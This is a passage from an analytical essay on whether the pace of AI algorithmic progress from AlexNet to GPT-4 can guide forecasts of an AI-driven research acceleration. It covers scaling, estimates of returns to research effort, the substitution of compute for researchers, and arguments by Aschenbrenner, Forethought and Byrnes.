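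Josephson concludes nearly the opposite from his team's review of published results. He argues that the most valuable innovations needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. The two positions conflict less if we separate discovering an idea from proving that it works at scale. Researchers found the Transformer with relatively little compute, but they needed thousands of times more to learn how far it could go. Tom Davidson, cited by Josephson, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most outside researchers have.

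### The bitter lesson and a reply

The best-known argument for compute over human insight is *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton argues that researchers usually treat their computing power as fixed, which makes building in human knowledge look like the best way to improve a system. In his view, computing becomes much cheaper over a slightly longer period, and general methods that can use more of it overtake the specialised ones.

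Sutton draws on examples from four fields to conclude that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation." In 1997, a program using deep search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Programs using search and learning from self-play later did the same in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

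The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied about a week later that machine learning still relied on human design, only in different places. People had designed convolutional networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in an image, and a network that had to learn to do this would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also chose the architecture, the training procedure and the labels. Brooks thought the total cost of a solution should include all this human work as well as the electricity.

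The history of these ideas partly supports both arguments. Convolutional networks fit Sutton's account because they needed far more compute to become useful. The history also supports Brooks, because people designed the networks' central assumption and labeled the ImageNet images. Sutton partly concedes the role of human design when he says that modern networks still use convolution.

The Transformer supports Sutton's argument more strongly, because it has fewer built-in assumptions about its input than a convolutional network and makes better use of parallel hardware. But someone still had to design it, and LSTMs make much poorer use of large amounts of compute. Chinchilla's correction also needed human judgement, because developers with plenty of compute had been dividing it badly between model size and training data. Methods that could use more compute did win, but progress also depended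 heavily on which methods people designed and how they used them.

Brooks' forecast was less successful. He expected rising costs and slower progress in chips to make ever larger networks unsustainable. Companies have instead kept increasing their spending, though he was right that the largest training runs would be too expensive for universities.

### Sutskever's two periods

In the interview with Patel, Sutskever called the years from roughly 2012 to 2020 an "age of research" and those from roughly 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling". In the first period, he said, researchers tried many ideas to see what worked. GPT-3 and the scaling laws then gave companies a recipe with predictable results, which made larger models a safer investment than open-ended research.

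Training compute grew faster before 2018 than afterwards, so the age of research was also a time of rapid scaling. The division fits the direction of research better than it fits the growth in compute. Barnett's list includes 11 innovations from before GPT-3's publication and 11 from between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Four of the earlier group made better use of hardware or helped spread training over many chips, compared with eight of the later group. The counts are small, and the list covers only methods that developers still used in 2024.

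The dates of the main ideas also fit this division. The Transformer came from the first period, and the work between GPT-3 and GPT-4 mostly enlarged it. Chinchilla's correction is a partial exception, because it was new research in the second period, but it was about how to scale.

Sutskever also thinks that a new age of research has begun, in which ideas will again matter more than the largest computers. He points out that AlexNet needed only two graphics chips and that no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64. He has a stake in this forecast because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, while Patel cited estimates that OpenAI alone spends $5 to 6 billion a year on experiments.

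## How much research effort the progress took

Three people built AlexNet, while the leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). We can't tell much about the speed of research from yearly progress unless we also know how much work went into it. If efficiency doubles each year with a constant workforce, research is easy to speed up by hiring, but hiring helps much less if the workforce also has to double each year to keep up that pace.

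### How fast the field grew

As one measure of the workforce, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) counts the people who wrote papers that OpenAlex, a database of research, lists under both computer vision and deep learning. Its figures imply that the number of authors grew about 600-fold from 2012 to 2022, or by a factor of 1.9 a year. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, the number grew about sixfold from 2015 to 2019.

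The figure of 600 probably overstates how many people joined the effort. Deep learning was a small specialty in 2012, and a vision researcher who switched to it from older methods counts as a new author. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow measures can grow far faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. A count of everyone in computer vision would show slower growth, so each unit of effort would appear to have produced more progress.

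Paper counts and conference attendance are also rough measures. A student's first paper counts as much as the one that introduced the Transformer, and both measures miss unpublished work at companies. That omission matters most towards the end of the period, when OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret.

Staff numbers at leading laboratories include people doing unpublished work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites two estimates that staff grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year, one for 2022 to 2024 and the other for 2023 to 2025. But these figures cover only the end of the decade and include staff who do no research. It is also impossible to follow the same laboratories back to 2012. In the data Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected for *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, OpenAI first appears in 2016 and Anthropic in 2022.

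Research effort also includes the compute used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. They also cite Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

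### The idea production function

Economists relate research effort to progress with an idea production function. The usual version comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, the level of technology, here the efficiency of software. I is the research effort at a given time, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology improves. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress at a given moment. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, which could happen if they duplicate each other's work.

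The returns to research effort, r, follow in three steps:

1. Suppose that technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, g_A and g_I. The left side of the formula is then constant.
2. The right side must be constant too, so the growth in effort has to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This requires λ × g_I = β × g_A.
3. Rearranging gives r = λ/β = g_A/g_I.

Under steady growth, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as yearly effort, so doubling cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r.

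In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used this approach to argue that ideas are getting harder to find. One of their cases was productivity in the American economy, meaning the output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, and Bloom's own method gives about 0.32. With an r of 0.32, doubling cumulative research effort raises productivity by about 25%.

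Erdil and colleagues reanalysed these data and got a similar r, but found only weak evidence that research effort had affected productivity (p = 0.13, which is not statistically significant). Productivity and effort had risen together so steadily that 67 years of data provided only about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. Bloom's conclusion therefore depends on assuming that more research leads to more progress. That assumption is reasonable, but his measure of effort, spending on intellectual property divided by the average earnings of college-educated men, is easier to dispute.

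### Estimates for software

Progress continues even if r is below 1, as long as the number of researchers keeps growing. Whether r is above or below 1 becomes important if AI systems take over the research, because better software then also increases the number of researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of computers, and doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. I is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress speeds up as software improves if r is above 1, because λ is then larger than β. It slows down if r is below 1 and continues at a constant rate if r is exactly 1.

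Erdil and colleagues estimated r for four kinds of software. SAT solvers look for values that make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best solution to certain planning problems.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Simple ratio | Median r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012 to 2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015 to 2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
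| SAT solvers | 1997 to 2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming | 1998 to 2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

In computer vision, efficiency doubled about 13.3 times in ten years while the number of authors doubled about 9.2 times, which gives the ratio of 1.45. For the last column, the researchers started with possible values for r from 0.03 to 37.5 and used the data to narrow that range. They had only one figure per field for the overall gain in efficiency, which they caution is too little data to test whether the formula itself is right. The intervals assume that it is, and three of the four include 1.

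They had much better data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, with 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024. They counted a gain of about 99 chess rating points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on the program's shared testing platform, which reflects the number of experiments more than the number of people. The estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so it doesn't rule out a value of 1 either.

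Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the simple ratio would have been 2.4, almost three times as high. The ratio is reliable only when both have been growing steadily for a long time. A young program can improve quickly even with constant effort, because easy improvements are still available, and using the ratio means wrongly attributing those gains to growth in effort. Deep learning was also young in 2012, so simple ratios for the decade up to GPT-4 may be too high.

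There is also some evidence that the estimate for chess reflects a real effect of effort, because a model that assumed effort made no difference fit the data significantly worse (p = 0.004). But people may have run more tests when progress looked promising, so progress may have partly caused the effort.

Chan and colleagues cite newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. They note substantial uncertainty in these estimates.

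### How the choice of efficiency gain changes r

For language models, r depends heavily on which estimate of software progress we use. Ho and colleagues' total gain of 22,000-fold is 14.4 doublings of efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold gain is 11.7 doublings, but without their two scale-dependent innovations it falls to 2.65-fold, or only 1.4 doublings. If cumulative research effort doubled k times over the same period, r is 14.4/k, 11.7/k or 1.4/k.

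Nobody has measured k for language models, so the table shows three possible values over nine years. Effort grows by about 47% a year in the first row, doubles every year in the second and nearly triples every year in the third.

| Doublings of effort (k) | r with a gain of 22,000 | r with 3,360 | r with 2.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.16 |
| 14 | 1.03 | 0.84 | 0.10 |

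In each row, r differs about tenfold between the first and last columns. For the same history of research effort, r can be well above 1 or far below it, depending on whether researchers get credit for gains that also required more training compute.

The 2.65-fold gain understates what researchers achieved because it leaves out better training text and the Transformer's benefit to small models. Including both, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain for small models at less than 100-fold, or at most 6.6 doublings. With nine doublings of effort, r would be at most 0.74, which is still below 1 but several times higher than 0.16.

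We should use the larger totals to describe what the research community and its increasing computing power achieved together. But we should count only the gains that don't need more compute when predicting what researchers could achieve with a fixed amount of training compute.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

These calculations treat research effort as a single quantity, but laboratories combine researchers with compute for experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits the result.

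Suppose researchers and compute have equal weight in the standard formula, and the number of researchers rises 100-fold while compute stays the same. Research output then rises about 30-fold if σ is 2 and 10-fold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, output rises only 1.98-fold, and the increase stays below 2-fold however many researchers join.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the mix of researchers and compute that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each laboratory chose the cheapest mix for the research it wanted to do. On that assumption, a laboratory should use σ% more compute per researcher when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper and the laboratories used much more of it, which led to an estimate of 2.58 for σ and suggested that researchers and compute are strong substitutes.

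They then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute, so its cost can rise even though chips get cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

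The data cannot settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's later estimate implies that OpenAI's experiments used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs that year.

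Using the wrong ratio of research to training compute would not affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, both could be wrong. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because assuming a fixed ratio keeps the number of large experiments constant in the data.

The first estimate is not very robust either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ just below 1 would make researchers and compute weak complements rather than substitutes.

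The history of individual ideas doesn't settle the question either, since researchers found the Transformer with little compute but needed much more to learn how far it could go. Chan and colleagues also consider the evidence mixed.

### Why estimates of r may be too low or too high

In the Epoch AI essay on software progress, Anson Ho argues that existing estimates of r contain two errors that work in opposite directions.

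The first makes r too low. Many estimates assume that software efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year, but Ho now thinks the factor is closer to 10. He expects the correction to raise r several-fold. But if r is calculated as a simple ratio of growth rates, replacing 3 with 10 raises it only by a factor of ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1. Ho is also unsure how fast software improved before the recent growth in post-training, so the correction may not apply to the decade up to GPT-4.

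The second error makes r too high. The estimates attribute all software progress to research effort, sometimes including experiment compute, but some of it came from using scale-dependent innovations with more training compute. In an example from Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), algorithmic progress would be half as fast with constant training compute, which halves the estimate of r. The two corrections would then almost cancel out, since 2.1 × 0.5 is close to 1.

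The right size for the second correction is unclear. Cunningham and colleagues accept that past innovations favoured large models, but suggest that researchers may have looked for such innovations because compute was growing. With constant compute, researchers might have worked on improvements that help at a fixed scale and found more of them. Past progress would then understate what researchers could do without larger training runs.

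Ho considers a self-sustaining acceleration less likely than he did before examining the evidence, though he doesn't rule it out. He points out that the problem of training compute may apply less to progress from better data.

The newest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), puts the returns for efficiency at 1.07, almost exactly at the threshold, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli argues that reaching the threshold is only one of two conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration. The other is about capability, which determines how many research tasks AI systems can perform at all. Efficiency affects only how much research they do on those tasks. He gives the example that no number of first-year computer science students could replace one outstanding researcher.

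Tasks that only humans can do therefore limit total research output. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, automating half of the tasks can raise output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour. He estimates the returns for capability at 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22), so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress led to a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. His model covers AI replacing human labour but leaves out limits on training and experiment compute, so it does not resolve Ho's second objection.

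### Whether AI can yet sustain the acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already helps its own development enough to speed it up without more staff or compute. In their model, better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort improves the software further. They multiply the strengths of these three effects, and the result has to exceed 1:

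- **Returns to research effort:** They use a value of 1, because software efficiency, laboratory staff and AI chips have all grown about threefold a year.
- **Capability gained from better software:** Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, they estimate that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. A doubling therefore adds about 4.5 points.
- **Research effort gained from more capable AI:** They have almost no direct evidence for this effect, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

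With an r of 1, research effort has to double for efficiency to double. The 4.5 points gained from one doubling of efficiency therefore have to double research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2 to 4% per point.

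The 9% figure is an average, and the trend may be rising. Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to increase as AI improves. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but may become so soon.

The 15% threshold also depends on the value they use for r. If r were 1.8, within the range Ho and Whitfill found, the threshold would fall to about 8.5%, and the reported fourfold gain would be just enough. If r were 0.5, the threshold would rise to about 31%.

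## Arguments that use the decade as a yardstick

Many forecasters use the pace of progress from AlexNet to GPT-4 to estimate how much AI systems could discover in a year, how soon a new kind of AI could replace language models, or how fast other research could move. How far that pace applies in each case depends on which of the decade's conditions would still hold.

### A decade of progress in a year

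Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument of this kind in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he counts progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and advises readers to trust the trend. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he considers what would follow once AI can do the work of AI researchers:

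1. Algorithmic efficiency has improved by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2. A decade at that rate brings a 100,000-fold gain.
2. A leading company could run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers, where it had a few hundred people in 2024.
3. They would have to share a limited amount of compute for experiments, so progress would not become a million times faster. It should still become at least ten times faster.
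4. AI would therefore make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

The yearly rate comes from the statistical fits by Erdil and Besiroglu and by Ho and colleagues. Aschenbrenner himself counts a gain of one to two orders of magnitude in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The low end of that range works out to about 300-fold over a decade.

He considers limited compute the most important obstacle. His main reply is that researchers can test ideas in small runs and extrapolate. He expects a leading company's training cluster to be able to run 100,000 GPT-4-level experiments in a year. Colleagues at AI laboratories agreed with him that avoiding bugs and uninformative experiments could save a factor of 3 to 10 on most projects. The decade's record gives his reply some support, since inventing the Transformer took little compute and a careful check could have found Chinchilla's correction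 without much compute either.

Aschenbrenner says the best counterargument came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the laboratories produce most of the progress on leading models. Bradbury argues that academics don't have enough compute, in which case adding researchers without adding compute would achieve little. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics worked on other problems until recently, and that they don't know the laboratories' unpublished methods. He also mentions a rumour that Google DeepMind has far more compute for experiments than OpenAI without being far ahead. In these comparisons, the groups differ in knowledge and choice of problem as well as compute, so they can't show what a million-fold increase in researchers would do.

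The tenfold figure depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If the two have equal weight in the standard formula, a million times as many researchers produce ten times the output when the elasticity is about 0.77. Whitfill and Wu's estimates ranged from about zero to 2.58, so the available data are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to far more than Aschenbrenner claims.

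A tenfold increase in research output would not by itself fit another decade of progress into one year, because the human workforce kept growing during the decade from AlexNet to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner guesses that research effort at a leading laboratory grew at most tenfold in four years. If effort had to grow tenfold every four years to keep progress steady, another decade of progress would take about 550 times as much work as researchers now do in a year. One year at ten times today's effort would bring only about 3.3 years of progress at the old rate.

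Aschenbrenner expects feedback to make up the difference, because better software would give the company more and better AI researchers and let them run more experiments on the same chips. He cites a 100-fold rise in efficiency over four years, during which effort rose tenfold or less. This implies an r of at least 2, well above the threshold of 1 for a self-sustaining acceleration. If efficiency actually rose only tenfold, r falls to 1.

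He also expects the last parts of a researcher's job to be hard to automate, delaying the acceleration by a couple of years. In his rough timetable, AI speeds up the work by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026 or 2027, by at least 3 a year later and by at least 10 in 2028 or 2029. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported to METR fit the first stage, although those gains are in workers' productivity, not the pace of algorithmic progress.

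Software must also have some upper limit. Aschenbrenner notes that 25 more orders of magnitude would mean training a model like GPT-4 with fewer than ten operations, which seems impossible. He considers five plausible because current methods are crude. For example, Llama 3 uses as much compute to predict the word "and" as to predict the answer to a hard question. In 2025, Forethought tried to estimate the limit by asking people how far efficiency could exceed the human brain's. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, its author calls these estimates especially speculative and accepts that his simulations should have used a wider range, with more weight on very large jumps.

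### Progress at fixed compute

Training compute grew enormously during the decade, whereas an acceleration based only on software would run on roughly the same chips throughout. Forethought uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate how much this matters. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, but at a constant 10^18 FLOP it would have risen only 155-fold. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 7 months in the first case and would have halved about every 13 months in the second. A decade at the slower rate would bring about a 600-fold gain, far below Aschenbrenner's 100,000-fold.

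Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the invention of the Transformer. Its advantage over the LSTM was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17. If the advantage kept growing at that rate, it was about 60-fold at 10^18, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for everything else. Without the Transformer, the halving time would be almost six years. This calculation leaves out better training data, but it shows how much a forecast at fixed compute depends on finding another invention of that size.

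Forethought accepts that if constant training compute halved the speed of algorithmic progress, this could very plausibly block a self-sustaining acceleration.

However, the past slowdown doesn't settle what would happen in future. If improvements mostly work at any scale, researchers draw on one pool of ideas, and past progress at fixed compute is a reasonable guide to later progress. If improvements depend on scale, each increase in compute makes new ones worthwhile. There might then be many more improvements left to find in an acceleration that started when the largest runs used 10^32 FLOP than in one that started at 10^27. Forethought leans towards thinking that larger systems leave more room for improvement. Its analogy is that good organisation probably helps a group of 10,000 people more than a group of 10. This makes the future rate uncertain, but it isn't evidence that the rate will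 be higher.

More compute can also make a good idea easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might have been 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so a researcher would have noticed the advantage without careful tuning.

The choice of rate already affects policy proposals. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP and also restrict research, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Forethought argues that if much of this fall depends on larger training runs, limiting their size would work better than the limit's supporters assume, and there would be less reason to restrict research.

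Improvements in data may also be hard to repeat. So far, developers have improved their data mostly by selecting good human work or paying experts to produce more. Once AI exceeds the best experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks AI can do this by reasoning for longer and by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. It expects data shortages to slow a software-driven acceleration by no more than a factor of two. It also argues that the slowdown would be about the same at every step, so progress would still speed up. That conclusion fails if good data becomes harder to produce as AI becomes more capable.

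### How soon a new paradigm could take over

Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, think language models will never become AGI and that AI needs a new paradigm, or basic approach. Steven Byrnes also expects a new paradigm, but he argues that this does not mean AGI is far away. In 2018, the best AI systems could not pass a school science test, and few people took language models seriously. Seven years later, language models could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Almost anyone in 2018 would have called that extremely unlikely, so Byrnes sees no basis for saying the same about the next paradigm developing from a few obscure papers into AGI within seven years, and he would start from about even odds.

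His opponent in that debate replied that the answer depends on where the count begins. About four decades passed between backpropagation in the early 1970s and AlexNet. Language models had also not become AGI after seven years, so we can't tell from them how long a paradigm takes to get there. Byrnes's example refutes a claim that big changes in AI always take much longer than seven years, but it doesn't establish even odds, because one case isn't enough to estimate how often changes happen that fast.

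Scott Alexander estimates the wait in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb which says that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In the law's usual form, the chance of waiting more than x further years is t/(t + x). Setting this to 75% gives x = t/3, so there is a 25% chance that the wait ends within another t/3 years. Alexander gives the figures for 25% and 50%, and the last column follows from the same formula.

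| Last advance | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

The 25% figures support Alexander's claim that needing a new paradigm is no reason to dismiss AGI in the next few years. But the same rule gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 or 48 years. The estimate also depends on which advance the rule starts from. Alexander's list of landmarks runs from neural networks in the 1950s, which would give a median wait of about 70 years, to models that reason at length in 2024, which would give about two. The rule estimates when a comparable advance will arrive but doesn't indicate whether it will be enough for AGI.

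Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter than the rule implies, because the number of researchers has grown so fast and AI will soon help them. He also expects a new paradigm to spread quickly once someone finds it. He argues that most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and "we've already scaled up". The growth in hardware supports his argument. Lee estimates that Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete a training run of GPT-4's size about every day and a half.

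A new method could use this hardware only if its computations suited the chips. One that worked through its data step by step, as LSTMs do, would gain much less from today's data centres. General software for storing data and dividing work among machines would carry over more easily than tools built around current networks. AI systems doing research would also face what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about Transformers from millions of human-written explanations and programs, and no such collection would exist for a new method. Developers could have AI write one, but that would take time and compute.

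### Near the ceiling, or thousands of improvements

Byrnes also uses the history of language models to argue about how research progresses within a paradigm. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he describes two schools of thought. One is that people working on a machine-learning task quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other is that there are a great many possible improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together improve efficiency by several orders of magnitude.

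Byrnes belongs to the first school. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer with well-chosen settings, better learning methods have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes up to 3-fold to mixtures of experts, less than 1.5-fold to five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and perhaps 2-fold to everything they left out. Making better use of particular hardware brings further but limited savings. If a company uses 34% of its chips' peak speed, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4, perfect utilisation would only triple the speed.

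Byrnes quotes a very different account from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei says leading companies regularly find improvements of a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10, and he guesses that their combined effect is now a factor of about 4 a year. About eight improvements of 1.2 would produce that. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, its utilisation might fall from 60% to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. Amodei might count that recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although an outsider would see only more chips at the same utilisation. Amodei has much better information than Byrnes, but Anthropic hasn't published the improvements, so outsiders can't check either account.

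The public evidence supports Byrnes's argument better for small Transformers than for image recognition. In the retraining experiments, newer components or recipes gave less than a fivefold gain, whereas Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain on ImageNet came from several network designs and many smaller changes. Byrnes says that he did not check the ImageNet record and that it might contradict his argument.

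His claim is also hard to disprove because it makes an exception for paradigm shifts. A large gain such as the Transformer's can count as a new paradigm, so only smaller gains are left to test the claim. If researchers find few improvements, that may be because few exist or because the rest are hard to find.

Byrnes and Aschenbrenner both expect AI to improve very fast at some point, but they interpret the record in opposite ways. Aschenbrenner's argument requires that many improvements to current methods remain undiscovered. Byrnes thinks few remain and expects the jump to come from a new paradigm, whose developers would quickly reach its limits. He believes this paradigm would need very little compute and would not depend on training data, so researchers could test ideas much faster than they can with language models. Those are predictions about an approach nobody has found yet, so the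 decade's record can't confirm them. If Byrnes is right about language models, automating research on them would bring much less than a 100,000-fold gain unless the automated researchers also found the new paradigm.

### Self-driving cars, robots and the selection effect

People chose this decade as a yardstick because they already knew it had gone well. If ten independent research programmes each have a 10% chance of a decade this fast, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will have one. Someone who looks back and picks the fastest programme would therefore often see progress this fast, even though it was unlikely for any particular programme.

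This selection effect is strongest when people apply the decade's pace to a different field or to an approach that doesn't exist yet. It matters less for Aschenbrenner's argument, which extends a trend in the same field, though the decade still starts at a famous success.

Self-driving cars and robots are useful comparisons because they drew on many of the same advances. Cars benefited directly from better image recognition, and companies invested heavily in them. Several people in the field predicted that self-driving cars would be widespread years too early. When OpenAI released GPT-4, driverless taxis carried passengers in only a few cities.

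Self-driving cars have advanced more slowly than image classification partly because driving requires much greater reliability. The winner of the last ImageNet classification contest had an error rate of 2.25%, but a car that overlooked 2% of pedestrians would be too dangerous to use. Progress in driving is also harder to measure. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so developers need hundreds of millions of miles to show directly that their cars have a lower rate. An ImageNet researcher could test a new network on thousands of photographs without endangering anyone.

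Robots also lack training data. Language models could learn from the internet, but Aschenbrenner points out that no similarly large collection of robot actions exists. Developers therefore have to rely on simulations, synthetic data and models trained on other material. He now regards robotics mainly as a machine-learning problem, which automated researchers could probably solve, and expects it to cause a delay of at most a few years. Forethought gives a reason for similar optimism, which is that learning methods can carry over to new tasks even when trained networks don't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the learning method behind AlphaZero worked for both games, and the Transformer spread from text to images, sound and robot control. A better learning method developed in a data centre might therefore also work in the physical world. It would still need data from that world,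 and experiments there can't run faster than the robots move.

### The conditions behind the decade's pace

Investment and skilled researchers were not enough to make self-driving cars advance as fast as language models. The table lists five conditions that helped machine learning between 2012 and 2023. For each one, it gives a reason the condition may not hold again and a possible reply.

| Condition | Why it may not hold again | Reply |
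|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run could rise about a million-fold | The budgets are already huge | The chips already exist, and a new method could use them at once |
| Many more researchers joined | AI already employs much of the available talent | AI systems can do more of the research |
| Older ideas, such as convolutional networks and backpropagation, were ready to use | Researchers have already used the best-known ones | Laboratories have other proposals that they have not tried at scale |
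| Researchers could test important ideas in days on a few chips | Some improvements only help in large runs | A small experiment today can use far more compute |
| Error rates and loss gave quick, clear results | Many other goals have no such measure | AI can help to write and check new tests |

Aschenbrenner thinks that several of these conditions are temporary. According to *Summary of situational awareness the decade ahead*, he expects growth in AI spending to slow eventually towards that of the whole economy, about 2% a year. He also expects gains from specialised chips and less precise number formats to run out. By the end of the 2020s, much of the world's best technical talent will probably be working on AI, and researchers will have found many of the easier improvements. He therefore thinks rapid progress is most likely before then, unless AI takes over the research.

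The replies are strongest for a new paradigm that runs well on existing chips. Its developers could skip most of the growth in compute that took up the decade, and existing tools would save them further work. The replies are weaker for an acceleration at fixed compute. AI could provide a far larger workforce than the field had during the decade, but there would be none of the growth in training compute that made the Transformer so valuable.

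### Whether other research could move as fast

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies a similar argument to technology as a whole, arguing that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in ten years. One premise is that the amount of intellectual work AI models can do grows more than twentyfold each year. Research in a data centre could benefit quickly, but much of biology also needs laboratory work and human trials. More thinking can help researchers choose better experiments, but it doesn't make cells grow faster.

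The question is especially important for alignment, research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Parts of this research seem to be moving quickly. *Is AI alignment on track?* gives examples of better models helping with the work, such as GPT-4 automatically explaining parts of GPT-2, which GPT-3 was not good enough to do. On this view, progress in AI also speeds up alignment research. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes an incredible pace of innovation in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, but adds that many people remain sceptical or dismissive of the field.

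Some researchers have become much less worried about AI. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough. These changes of opinion are weak evidence about the speed of research, since people may also have decided that the problem was easier than they thought. Transformer itself considers some of the biggest problems far from solved.

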